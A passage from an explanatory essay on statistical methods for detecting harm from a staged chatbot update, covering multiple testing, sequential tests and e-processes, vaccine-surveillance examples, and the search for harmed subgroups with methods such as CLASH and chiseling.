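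Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the company tests 100 groups at the 5% level and the update harms none of them, it should expect about five false alarms. It can lower the threshold for each group to 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. But the test of the 1% subgroup would then need 2.8 times as many members. That requires about 500,000 users in each arm, so the two arms together would take every user the company has. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) observes that small groups are both hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance.

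One remedy is to ignore effects below a minimum size. Designers of clinical trials and A/B tests normally specify the smallest effect they care about anyway, and Adam and colleagues use it as a setting in their method. But a minimum can exclude small harms that add up across many users. A rise of 0.1 percentage points among 500,000 users means 500 extra cases, compared with 100 for a rise of one percentage point among 10,000 users.

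A company can also set a minimum group size. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) does this by choosing a share of the population, such as 1%, and considering the average effect on the 1% whom the change affects worst. As the share gets smaller, this average can only get worse or stay the same, so a smaller share makes the standard stricter. A company can estimate the average only for groups defined by recorded features, and the true worst-affected 1% must fare at least as badly as the 1% it identifies. Kallus applied the method to a hypothetical change in French job-search counselling and found a small average benefit but a negative effect on a substantial part of the population.

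The average over the chosen share can hide a harm, just as the overall average can. In the first example of the warmer chatbot, the update harmed 100 people out of a million. The worst-affected 1% would include those 100 people and 9,900 whom the update did not affect, so the average effect on this 1% would be a hundredth of the average effect on the people it harmed.

So the minimum size should depend on how bad the harm is. Irritating a hundred people with the chatbot's new tone does not justify withdrawing an update, but causing a hundred relapses into an eating disorder might. Adam and colleagues make a similar distinction about what to do after a signal. They suggest that investigators may stop a trial for everyone if the harm is death, but only for the affected group if the harm is slow app startup. Investigators may also decide to continue the trial for everyone if a drug causes headaches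 but cures cancer.

This last case departs from the rule that harm to any group should end an experiment, and there is a good argument for doing so. Suppose the update raises the rate of a serious harm from 1% to 2% among 10,000 users, but lowers it from 1% to 0.9% among the other 990,000. It causes 100 extra cases in the first group and prevents 990 in the second. If the company withdraws the update to protect the first group, 990 people in the second will suffer harm that the update would have prevented. They are harder to notice than the 100 because nobody can tell which users they are, but the harm to them is just as serious.

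Kallus objects to treating such a decision as a choice between two lotteries, in which only the overall distribution of outcomes matters. A policymaker may prefer the better distribution, but the people harmed by the change do not receive the benefits that go to others. I think both arguments have force when the company must give everyone the same version. If it can identify the 10,000, it can leave them on the old chatbot and give the update to everyone else.

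## Testing repeatedly as data arrive

The sample sizes so far assume that the company runs the test once. During a staged rollout, somebody will check the results every morning and want to act on the first bad one. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once, running it every morning raises the chance of at least one false alarm above 5%, because random variation could push the result past the threshold on any of those days.

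In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) measured how often repeated testing produces false alarms by simulating trials of a reading app that has no effect. They compared the app's users with a control group after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stopped as soon as an ordinary 5% test was positive. By the tenth test, 19.5% of the simulated trials had produced a false alarm, and by the hundredth, 37.6% had. When they tested only once, at the end, 5.1% of the trials produced a false alarm.

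The chance of a false alarm would be higher if each look used only new data. In 100 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is more than 99%. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a daily check at the 5% level will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year, which is true if each check uses only that day's data. Checks on the running total raise false alarms less often, because successive totals share most of their data, but the chance of at least one still approaches 100% if the monitoring never ends.

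A sequential test allows repeated checks of the data as they arrive while keeping the probability of at least one false alarm, across all the checks, at or below a chosen level, α.

### Checks planned in advance

The oldest remedy in clinical trials is to fix the number of checks beforehand and make each one stricter. Pocock's method uses the same threshold every time. For two equally spaced checks and a one-sided α of 5%, that threshold is 1.88 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for a single test. O'Brien and Fleming's method sets a very strict threshold early and lowers it later, in this case from 2.37 at the first check to 1.68 at the second.

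O'Brien–Fleming suits a trial run mainly for its final result, because its last threshold is hardly higher than an ordinary test's. It is less suited to catching harm early. In the trial that Adam and colleagues simulated, Pocock's threshold would have raised the chance of stopping at the midpoint from about 20% to about 38%.

Both methods assume a fixed timetable. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, specifies how much of α the trial may have used by each stage. The investigators can then calculate each threshold at the time of the check, even if the data arrived faster or slower than expected.

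*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) works through a small example from vaccine monitoring. Monitors compare the number of illnesses in the first four weeks after vaccination with the number in the following eight. If the vaccine is harmless, each illness has a one in three chance of falling in the first four weeks. The monitors can test twice with a total α of 5%, and the first test may use up to half of it. After four illnesses, the only result unlikely enough to count as a signal is that all four fell in the first four weeks, which has a probability of 1.2% if the vaccine is harmless. If there is no signal, the monitors wait for three more illnesses and signal if at least five of the seven fell in the first four weeks. The chance of a false alarm over both tests is 4.9%.

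This calculation assumes that nobody later corrects the data. Suppose all four illnesses appear to fall in the first window and the monitors signal, but one date turns out to be wrong. Only three of the four then fall in that window, which happens by chance 11% of the time. A chatbot company would have the same problem if human reviewers overturned some of the labels that triggered an alarm. Silva and Maro solve this by deciding beforehand how many corrections to allow for and setting thresholds strict enough that the chance of a false alarm stays within α even after those corrections.

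### Wald's test and its use for vaccines

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, requires no timetable. The monitor states two hypotheses, for example that harm occurs at the background rate and that it occurs at R times that rate. After each observation, the monitor calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first.

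For rare cases that occur independently, the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution. If the monitor has seen k cases where the background rate would lead to μ on average, the ratio of the two Poisson probabilities is

[(Rμ)^k · exp(−Rμ)/k!] / [μ^k · exp(−μ)/k!] = R^k · exp(−(R − 1)μ).

Each case multiplies the ratio by R, and exposure without a case shrinks it. Wald's test signals harm when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and no harm when it falls to β/(1 − α), where β is the acceptable probability of missing the harm. With an α of 5% and 80% power (β = 20%), these boundaries are 16 and about 0.21.

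The monitor has to choose R before knowing how large the harm is, and a poor choice can hide the harm. If R is 3 but the true rate is 1.5 times the background, the ratio tends to shrink as data accumulate, because a 50% increase is closer to no increase than to a tripling.

The maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, avoids this choice. At every look, the monitor inserts whichever value of R fits the data best, which is k/μ when there are more cases than expected. The logarithm of the ratio is then

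k · ln(k/μ) − (k − μ),

and it is set to zero when k is at or below μ. Choosing R after seeing the data inflates the ratio, so Wald's boundaries no longer apply. Instead, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, the monitor computes a critical value before surveillance begins, from α, the number of looks and the expected sample size at each.

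MaxSPRT can react too strongly to a very early case. If the first case appears when only 0.01 were expected, the best-fitting R is 100 and the ratio is already 37. Kulldorff and Silva found in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* that requiring a minimum number of cases can increase power and shorten the average time to a signal, for the same α. Single early cases can then no longer trigger false alarms, so the threshold for later cases can be lower.

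The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network of health plans that share patient records with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, developed MaxSPRT for vaccine monitoring. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes an early use, in which eight health plans supplied weekly data on a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 surveillance systems and found that the Poisson version of MaxSPRT was the most common test, used in 44% of cases. Silva and Kulldorff concluded that monitors should get data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive.

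*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied Poisson MaxSPRT to the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. The researchers did the analysis retrospectively, but they repeated the test for each month from March 2021, using only the data that had reached the database by that date. They calculated expected cases from rates in 2018 and 2019. The first signal for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, came on 30 April 2021, at the second monthly test. The first for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, came on 30 September. Both came before the Korean regulator acted on these harms. The test gave no signal for heart attacks, or for a bowel condition included as a negative control.

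The researchers chose these outcomes knowing which ones regulators had since linked to the vaccines, so the result shows that the method can find an already identified harm. A single negative control is weak evidence about false alarms. An older test on drugs had a similar result. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, Brown and colleagues applied MaxSPRT to six years of data on about eight million members of US health plans. They detected four of five known drug harms and got no signal from either of two negative controls.

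### An e-process for rare cases

Wald's ratio can also be used without a planned end or a lower boundary. If R is fixed in advance and the update is harmless, so that cases occur at the background rate, the ratio R^k · exp(−(R − 1)μ) averages exactly 1 over all the counts that chance could produce. The factor by which each new day's data multiply the ratio also averages 1, so no rule for deciding when to stop can raise the ratio's average above 1. A running measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process.

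By Ville's inequality, if there is no harm, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the monitor stops as soon as the ratio reaches 20. If the probability of this were above 5%, the expected value at stopping would be more than 0.05 × 20, or 1, because the ratio is never negative. That would contradict the defining property of an e-process, which is that its expected value at stopping is at most 1 when there is no harm. The monitor can therefore check the data every hour, extend the stage or stop early, and the probability of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

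Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users of the old chatbot would suffer a certain serious harm over the length of a stage. The first stage of the warmer chatbot has 10,000 users, so μ is 1 by the end of it. The company sets R at 3 and α at 5%. With four cases at the end of the stage, the ratio is 3^4 · exp(−2), or about 11, which is below the threshold of 20 and raises no alarm. With five cases it is about 33, which raises the alarm. A single fixed test at the end would signal at four cases, because chance produces four or more only 1.9% of the time. In this example, being able to test at any time therefore requires one more case to raise the alarm.

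The timing of the cases also matters. If the fourth case had come two-thirds of the way through the stage, the ratio would have reached about 21, triggering the company's alarm. The company would not have to cancel the alarm if the ratio later fell to 11, because the guarantee covers the highest value the ratio ever reaches.

### Tests as bets

Statisticians often describe an e-process as the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that there is no harm. The odds are fair if the claim is true, so the gambler then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. In the chatbot example, the gambler's money triples with every case observed and shrinks by 86% each time the expected number of background cases rises by one.

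The description helps in designing tests, because the size of the bet determines how quickly the gambler gets rich when the harm is real. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the average time to an alarm is approximately the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth of the log-likelihood ratio. The table applies this to the Poisson example and gives the number of background cases the company should expect by the time of the alarm. Multiplying that number by 10,000 gives the number of users. The figures are slightly low, because the ratio usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

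| True harm rate | Bet on a doubling (R = 2) | Bet on a tripling (R = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times background | 75 | often no alarm |
| 2 times background | 7.8 | 15 |
| 3 times background | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 times background | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Betting on a doubling detects a tripled rate nearly as fast as betting on a tripling does, and it detects a doubled rate much faster. The company can also put half its stake on each bet. The average of two e-processes is an e-process, so the threshold of 20 still applies to the average. At worst, one bet falls to zero and the other has to reach 40.

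An alarm indicates that the rate is above the background rate, but not by how much. A confidence sequence gives a range of plausible rates, updated at every look. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one planned look, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing it at all looks simultaneously. The monitor constructs the sequence by running an e-process against each possible rate and keeping the rates not yet rejected.

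For an upper limit on the harm rate, the monitor can bet against each candidate rate by assuming that the true rate is half as high. After k cases among n users, the rates not yet rejected are those below about

(6 + 1.4k)/n.

If none of 10,000 users has been harmed, the upper limit is 0.06%, twice the limit from the rule of three. Unlike the rule of three, the method still works if a case has appeared by the next look. A gambler who bet on a true rate of zero would get the smaller upper limit of 3/n as long as there were no cases, but would lose everything at the first case and could not reject any further rates.

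### Harm that begins later

The tests so far are designed to detect a harm that has been present since launch. Some harms begin later, for example when users start sharing a dangerous prompt or when the company edits the chatbot's standing instructions in the third week. An e-process that starts at launch is slow to detect these. Suppose the chatbot causes no extra harm during a period in which five background cases are expected and five occur. An e-process that bets on a tripled rate will have fallen from 1 to about 0.01 by the end of that period. If the rate then triples, its value has to rise from 0.01 to 20, which takes 2.5 times as much exposure as rising from 1 to 20.

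Change detection addresses this by starting a new e-process at every look and combining them. Farran gives each one a share of the initial stake, with half going to the first, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on. Because the shares add up to 1, the combination keeps the original guarantee that the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long monitoring lasts. But later processes get very small shares, so one that starts on the tenth day has to grow to 2,200 before it can trigger an alarm alone.

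The alternative is to add up the restarted processes, giving each one full weight, and accept that a false alarm will come eventually. With a threshold of 20, the average wait for the first false alarm is at least 20 checks. That may be acceptable for monthly checks, but a company that checks daily would need a threshold of about 365 to make the average wait at least a year.

Restarts do not solve the problem of a harm that takes several days of use to develop. New users join at every stage of a rollout, so on any date only some users have used the chatbot long enough to be at risk. To account for this, the company can count exposure from each person's first day of use and include only the days on which the harm could occur.

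### Monitors of deployed prediction models

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to prediction models that are already in use. Neither tested its monitor on harms from chatbots.

Farran's monitor records where each outcome falls within the model's predicted range, and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. Farran tested it on 10,000 synthetic data streams, each with a change after 2,500 observations. It raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of them. The average delay in detecting the change was 77 observations when the change was abrupt and affected all inputs, and 189 when it was gradual. The delay was 1,919 observations when the change began in a small region of the inputs and spread in steps, which is the nearest equivalent to a harm that starts in a small group.

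ADWIN, an existing method, was faster in all three situations, with average delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations, and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. But it has no guarantee on false alarms over a whole stream, so the rate could be higher on longer streams or different data. The guarantee is a clearer advantage over four other standard detectors, which raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams on their default settings.

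In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) monitored models that predict which US mortgage holders will repay early. A fall in interest rates changes how many people repay early but doesn't necessarily make a model worse at identifying them. Xu's tests therefore take the monthly number of repayments as given and check only whether the model still ranks highly the loans that are repaid early. One test starts a new confidence sequence every month and raises an alarm when no single value lies in all the sequences. If nothing has changed, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 months.

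Xu ran the tests on 20,000 loans a month from January 2016 to August 2025. In April 2018, the restarting test signalled a decline in a model not retrained since 2015, and in August 2019 it signalled an improvement in a model retrained every year. An e-process that ran from January 2016 without restarting gave no signal for either model. However, it tested for something different, a fall below a fixed tolerance, so the comparison does not prove that restarting is better. The detection delays are also unknown, because nobody knows when the real changes occurred.

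Both monitors also require the true outcome of every prediction. Mortgage records show who repaid, but a chatbot company seldom learns what a user did after the conversation. Work on language models has so far tended to address other problems. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes an e-process that runs within a single response and signals when a separate model's scores suggest that the response is going wrong. It does not test whether an update has raised the rate of harm across users. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that deployed models need sequential alarms for changes in their behaviour.

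### Power, background rates and delay

A guarantee against false alarms is of little use if the test rarely detects harm. For example, an e-process that always stays at 1 satisfies the definition but never signals. Useful e-processes also have less power than a test planned for a single look. When Patra and Jha gave their reading app a small real effect, an e-process had detected it in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, while a fixed test planned for that size would have detected it in 52%. By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-process had detected it in 92%. When the app had no effect, the same e-process raised false alarms in only 2.2% of trials. Part of the power was lost because Ville's inequality covers monitoring that goes on forever, which is more protection than the trial needed.

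In the chatbot example, if the true rate is three times the background rate, a fixed test at the end of the first stage has a 35% chance of detecting the harm. The e-process, checked continuously, has about a 23% chance of detecting it by then. A company that is certain to look at the data only once should use the fixed test. But few companies can promise that, and the e-process lets a company carry evidence into the next stage.

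The guarantee also depends on an accurate estimate of the background rate. If the company expects one case per 10,000 users but the true rate is two, a bet on a tripling tends to grow even though the update is harmless, and a false alarm is almost certain eventually. If the company overestimates the background rate, it may miss a real harm. Clusters of cases, such as when many people copy one viral prompt, can also cause false alarms because the Poisson formula assumes that cases are independent.

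*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that while the Vaccine Safety Datalink was developing its tests, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement. Earlier studies had led the team to expect the opposite. The recorded rate of seizures had been rising strongly, probably because the health plans had become better at collecting data. A chatbot company that improves its detection of harmful conversations just before an update could similarly mistake the extra cases for an effect of the update.

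Silva and Maro recommend a version of MaxSPRT that treats the background rate as an estimate when the historical comparison group is less than five times as large as the group under surveillance. This version accounts for chance variation in the historical data, but not for changes in how people collect the data.

A control group avoids both problems. If the two groups are the same size and the update is harmless, each new case is equally likely to come from either group, whatever the background rate. A bet on a tripling then multiplies the ratio by 1.5 for each case among users with the update and by 0.5 for each case in the control group. The ratio passes 20 after eight cases if all of them come from the updated group. If the rate has tripled, the company needs about 57,000 users in each group on average, compared with 23,000 users in total when it knows the background rate exactly. Even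 so, historical rates for chatbot harms are rarely good enough to justify the smaller test.

Delays in recording make early counts look reassuring. If people report a harm weeks after it happens, the company will count users as exposed long before their cases can appear. Jeong and colleagues corrected for this by using earlier records to estimate what proportion of cases would have reached the database by each date, then reducing the expected count to match. In the chatbot example, if only 40% of cases are usually on record by the end of the stage, the company should compare its four cases with an expected 0.4 instead of 1. The ratio is then 36 instead of 11, which is high enough to trigger the alarm. The correction requires knowing how long reports usually take, which a company may not know for a new kind of harm. Some systems in Leite's review instead postponed the analysis until the records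 were more complete.

### Choosing the false-alarm level

The usual α of 5% is a convention from research, where a false positive adds an error to the literature. A false alarm in a staged rollout may cost a few days' delay, while a missed harm could mean that people relapse into an eating disorder. Polson and colleagues show that the threshold that minimises expected cost is

(probability of no harm × cost of a false alarm) / (probability of harm × cost of a missed harm),

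where the probabilities are the monitor's estimates before seeing any data.

If the company initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the harm exists, a threshold of 20 is right when missing the harm would be about five times as bad as a false alarm. If it initially thinks the chance is 10%, the same threshold is right only when a false alarm would be more than twice as bad as missing the harm. Few people would accept that weighting for a serious injury. The formula is only a rough guide to the threshold, because it compares signalling now with not signalling at all and ignores the option of waiting for more data.

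A lower threshold also gives an earlier alarm. In the example of a tripled rate, lowering the threshold from 20 to 5 cuts the average exposure before an alarm from 2.3 expected background cases to about 1.2, or from roughly 23,000 users to 12,000. But it raises the upper limit on the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 20%. If the company tests many subgroups separately, these chances add up and it needs a further correction. For a single serious harm, though, it may be reasonable to accept up to a 20% chance of an unnecessary pause in order to detect the harm after about half as many people have been exposed.

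## Finding a harmed subgroup that nobody named in advance

The tests described so far need a list of the subgroup's members or a recorded feature that identifies them. The company with the warmer chatbot may not think of eating disorders until a user relapses, but it can still search its records for any group that fared worse with the update. If it searches enough groups, some will look harmed just by chance, so it needs stronger evidence of harm to a group it found by searching than to one it named beforehand.

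### How quickly the groups multiply

Suppose the company records ten yes-or-no facts about each user, such as whether they write in Portuguese or mostly use the chatbot at night. Taken one at a time, these facts define 20 groups. Combinations of two facts add 180 groups, and combinations of three add another 960. For each fact, a group can include only users for whom it is true, only users for whom it is false, or both, which makes 3^10 − 1, or 59,048, groups in all. Most of them will contain very few users early in the release. If the company sorts 10,000 users by all ten facts, it gets 1,024 groups with an average of about ten users each.

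The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm probability among the groups, as in the earlier example of testing 100 groups at 0.05% each. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the correction works no matter how much the groups overlap.

For the e-process that bets on a tripled rate, dividing α by 100 raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000. In a group where one background case is expected by the end of the stage, the company then needs nine cases to signal harm, instead of five for a single test.

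| Groups tested | Threshold | Cases needed when one is expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 18 |

Each case triples the ratio, so the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. A hundredfold increase in the number of groups requires only four or five more cases.

Four extra cases are still a lot when the harm is rare. If the update triples the rate, the group will have three cases on average by the end of the stage. The chance of at least five is 18%, but the chance of at least nine is only 0.4%. The company could wait for more data, but then an average of 59,000 members of the group would be exposed before an alarm, up from 23,000, and about 18 would be harmed instead of seven.

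Betting on a larger increase works better for a small group that the update harms severely. In a group of 100 people with a background rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of cases is 0.01. If the company bets that the rate is 100 times the background, two cases raise the ratio to about 3,700, above the threshold for 100 groups. The bet on a tripling would need seven cases to pass that threshold.

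The company can also divide the 5% unequally. If clinicians say beforehand that one group is especially vulnerable, the company can give that group half. In the example with one expected case, it would then signal after six cases in that group or ten in any of the other 99. Alternatively, the company can average the 100 e-processes and signal when the average reaches 20. This happens at the latest when one of them reaches 2,000, and sooner if several groups show some evidence of harm. However, the average alone does not identify the harmed group.

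Preventing even one false alarm across all groups can be too strict a standard when there are many candidates, because it may leave very few groups selected (Gui, Small and Ren, 2026, *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*). Their method, which they use to study who gains from a college education, instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the groups selected. A rate of 10% would suit a list of groups whose conversations staff will then read, because a few wasted hours do little damage. It would suit an automatic pause less well, because a single falsely flagged group would stop the release.

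With a different standard, small groups still pose the difficulty that Gui and colleagues describe, which is that only a few results are possible. If 0.1 cases are expected, chance produces at least one case 9.5% of the time and at least two 0.5% of the time. A test at the 5% level therefore cannot signal a harm until the second case, which leaves most of its permitted false-alarm probability unused.

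### Scanning groups that overlap

The Bonferroni correction is also too strict when groups share members. If every harmed Portuguese speaker in the sample also uses the chatbot at night, "Portuguese speakers" and "Portuguese speakers at night" will contain the same cases. A chance cluster would trigger both alarms together, but Bonferroni counts them as two separate chances of a false alarm.

A tree-based scan statistic takes the overlap into account. In drug and vaccine monitoring, the tree usually classifies diagnoses, from broad types of disease down to specific conditions. A chatbot company could classify conversations instead. Its health branch might divide into dieting, medicines and sleep, with a smaller branch for fasting under dieting. At every branch, the monitor compares the observed number of cases with the expected number, using the same likelihood ratio as MaxSPRT.

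The monitor keeps the largest value found anywhere in the tree. To estimate how large that maximum could be by chance, it simulates many datasets with no extra harm and runs the whole search on each one. With 999 simulated datasets, the real maximum is a signal at the 5% level if it ranks among the top 50 of all 1,000 maxima. Overlapping branches rise and fall together in the simulations too, so the method does not correct for them as if they were independent tests.

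A control group makes the simulation simple, because the company can shuffle the labels that show which users received the update and leave their outcomes as they are. If the update was assigned at random and changed nobody's outcome, every shuffled assignment was as likely as the real one. The company should shuffle the labels by user rather than by conversation, since conversations from the same person resemble each other.

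Particle physicists calibrate their searches in the same way. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) distinguishes the local p-value, the probability that a result so strong would arise by chance at one particular place, from the global p-value, the probability that one would arise by chance anywhere in the search. The CDF experiment, for example, scanned 5,036 distributions of data from 399 types of particle collision. Physicists calculate the global p-value for such a search by repeating the complete analysis on simulated data that contain no new particle.

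The global p-value depends on what counts as "anywhere". Grosso and colleagues observe that a fluctuation may look notable to a student who runs one analysis and unremarkable to the head of an experiment that runs hundreds. They recommend that analysts state the range of places they corrected for. A chatbot company that tests 100 groups for ten kinds of harm makes 1,000 comparisons, which raises the threshold in the Poisson example from nine cases to 11. If the company releases an update every fortnight, some updates will raise false alarms even when each search uses the right threshold.

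Machine learning makes the range of subgroups searched harder to define, because a flexible model can respond to patterns that nobody listed. The analyst can still validly calibrate the search by repeating it on data with no effect, but may have to retrain the model each time.

### CLASH: weighting people by their probability of harm

Adam and colleagues propose CLASH, a method that uses machine learning to decide which people a stopping test should count. It needs an experiment with a control group and some recorded features, but no predefined list of groups. At each check, it follows three steps.

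CLASH first estimates the update's effect on people with each participant's features. It divides the participants into several parts, five in the simulations, and estimates the effects for each part using only data from the others. One suitable model is a causal forest, a collection of decision trees built to find combinations of features for which outcomes with and without the update differ. If the estimates for a participant used data from their own part, a bad outcome that happened to them by chance would raise the estimated harm for people like them, and the test would then count that same outcome as evidence.

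CLASH then turns each estimate into a weight between 0 and 1. If the estimated effect is t, with standard error s, the weight is

w = 1 − Φ((δ − t)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution and δ is the smallest harm the company cares about. The weight is approximately the probability that the update harms people with those features by more than δ.

In the last step, the company runs a standard stopping test, but with weighted averages in place of plain ones and the sum of the weights in place of the number of participants. It can keep whichever test it already uses, such as O'Brien–Fleming.

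Suppose the update harms 12.5% of users by 0.5 standard deviations and does not affect the rest. The plain average effect is about 0.06. Let δ be 0.1, and suppose the model estimates both effects correctly but with a standard error of 0.2. Members of the harmed group get a weight of 0.98 and everyone else gets 0.31, so the weighted average effect is about 0.16. Once more data reduce the standard error to 0.05, the weights are nearly 1 and 0.02, the weighted average is 0.43, and the test is close to one run on the harmed group alone.

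Adam and colleagues simulated experiments with 4,000 participants and checks after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. In the main comparison, three of five yes-or-no features together defined a minority of 12.5% of participants. The treatment harmed this minority and either had no effect on the majority or slightly benefited it. CLASH stopped the experiment more often than a test on all participants or SUBTLE, an earlier method for unknown groups. SUBTLE is built on a sequential test that averages the likelihood ratio over many possible effect sizes. For large harms, CLASH did as well as a test for which the minority was specified in advance. When the treatment harmed nobody, CLASH stopped no more often than the other methods.

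In the software update experiment described earlier, CLASH and the test on the worst region alone both stopped after 40,000 participants. The test on everyone stopped after 60,000, and SUBTLE after 80,000. These figures come from a single ordering of the data that was favorable to CLASH. When Adam and colleagues shuffled the participants 1,000 times, CLASH stopped after 57,200 on average, 11% earlier than the test on everyone, which averaged 64,420. The test on the worst region alone averaged 48,500.

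The guarantees for CLASH are asymptotic. As the amount of data grows without limit, the weights approach 1 for harmed participants and 0 for the others, and the chance of stopping a harmless experiment approaches zero. No theorem bounds that chance after 5,000 users. In simulations with only 200 participants, neither CLASH nor the test on everyone was likely to stop the experiment. With 100 features, CLASH still did better than the test on everyone, but it performed poorly with 500.

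The real experiment was also easier than the search a chatbot company faces. The worst region was neither tiny nor defined by a combination of features, and the outcome was a count of bad experiences rather than a rare yes-or-no event. In another test on samples from the same data, the worst region made up 29% of participants, and CLASH needed samples of about 90,000 to perform nearly as well as the test in which the region was specified in advance.

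By comparison, a company that can list the members of the 1% subgroup whose harm rate rises from 1% to 2% still needs about 1,800 of them in each arm. With that sample, CLASH would have to find the group from roughly 36 cases with the update and 18 without, among about 3,600 cases in the rest of the sample, and then perform as well as a test that was given the group from the start.

### Chiseling and splitting the data

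The usual way to keep the search for a harmed group from biasing the test is to split the data. The company searches one half of its users for a group that looks harmed, then tests only that group in the other half. Because the second half was not used to choose the group, an ordinary test is valid there, and the company does not have to correct for the thousands of groups it considered in the first half.

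But each half then contains only about half of the cases. In the example where a 1% subgroup has a harm rate of 1%, a stage of 10,000 users contains one harmed person on average, and the chance that both halves contain at least one harmed person is about 15%. With 50,000 users and five expected cases, the chance is 84%, but one case in each half would hardly be enough to discover the group, let alone confirm it. Bi and colleagues warn that a rare group may be entirely missing from one part.

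*Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) presents a method that wastes less of the data. The paper uses it to search for people who benefit from a treatment, but it works equally well for harm if a higher outcome is worse. The analyst starts with everyone in the candidate group and usually trains a first model on the outcomes of a small random sample. The analyst then removes the users the model predicts the update harms least, one at a time, and may look at the outcomes of those removed. After each new outcome, the analyst can retrain the model and change which users to remove next, but can never put anyone back.

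The outcomes of the people still in the group stay hidden and do not influence who remains. They therefore behave like a fresh random sample from the group, however complicated its definition has become. The analyst can test their average at several points, using part of α each time, and report the first group that passes. The thresholds for later tests account for the larger groups having failed.

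The method limits the probability of reporting a group whose true average is at or below a chosen cutoff. For the rate of a yes-or-no outcome, such as the share of users who receive a dangerous answer, the limit holds at any sample size if users are independent. For the difference between users with and without the update, the main result is asymptotic, but Cheng and colleagues also give a version for yes-or-no outcomes that holds at any sample size. The guarantee applies to the group's average, so some members may be unharmed. It also covers only one analysis, so a company that repeated the search at every stage would have to divide α among the stages.

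Cheng and colleagues scored the usefulness of a reported group by multiplying its share of the population by how far its average exceeds the cutoff. In simulated experiments with 100 features, the target group made up 1% to 50% of the population. At its best setting, chiseling scored 20% to 59% higher than the best competing method, and 40% to 150% higher when the task was to find a group with a high rate of a yes-or-no outcome.

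These gains are relative, because the researchers chose sample sizes at which the methods had some chance of success. A company cannot use them to estimate how many users it needs to find a group that makes up 1% of the total. The simulations with yes-or-no outcomes used a cutoff rate of 90%, so they are also poor evidence about outcomes that happen to one person in a thousand.

The researchers also applied chiseling to a survey experiment with 36,501 people. Support for more government spending was about 35 percentage points higher on average when the question mentioned "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare". Chiseling used 152 features to find a group of about 4% of the sample, some 1,500 people, in which the wording made a difference of 50 points. That effect is much larger than most harms from a software update.

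A staged rollout offers another way to confirm a finding. The company can search for a harmed group among all of the first 10,000 users, then check the finding among all 40,000 who join at the next stage. But more members of the suspected group would then receive the update, which is hard to justify if the harm is grave. The company could instead keep the group on the old version and confirm the harm by reading conversations.

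Repeatedly splitting the same data does not give this protection. León and Anderson (2026), in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, analyse a search that keeps a candidate group only if it appears harmed in both halves of at least 90% of random splits. They show that this rule is nearly equivalent to testing the group once at the 5% level, with no allowance for the number of groups searched. To allow for that number, they simulate the largest result that chance could produce across all the candidates, much as a scan statistic does.

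### Why the worst-looking group looks too bad

Even when the harm is real, the group a search picks out will tend to look worse than it is. Suppose the company compares 100 separate groups of 1,000 users, and the true harm rate in every group is 0.1%. Each group has one case on average, but the chance that at least one group has four or more is about 85%. If the company reports the worst group's rate without correcting it, that rate will usually be at least four times too high. The rest of the users will look slightly safer than they are, because the company has removed an unlucky group from their average.

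The software update experiment shows how misleading early regional results can be. When CLASH stopped it at 40,000 participants, the update appeared to have raised the measure of bad experience by 46% in Region 2 and 30% in Region 6. In the full data, the increases were 7% and 1%, and the 1% increase was indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for Region 4 changed from a 14% improvement to a 6% worsening. Only the estimate for the worst region stayed roughly the same, falling from a 57% increase to 47%.

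Some of these changes are many times larger than the reported standard errors, so picking out extreme results can't fully explain them. The first 40,000 participants may have differed from later ones, or the standard errors may have been too small. Either way, a company that withdrew the update from every region that looked worse at that point would have withdrawn it from one region with no clear harm and kept it in another with a small harm.

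One remedy is to estimate the exaggeration and subtract it. León and Anderson randomly reweight the participants many times, choosing the group again each time. They record how much the random weights raised the winning group's estimate, and subtract the average from the original result. They make a similar correction for the people outside the group.

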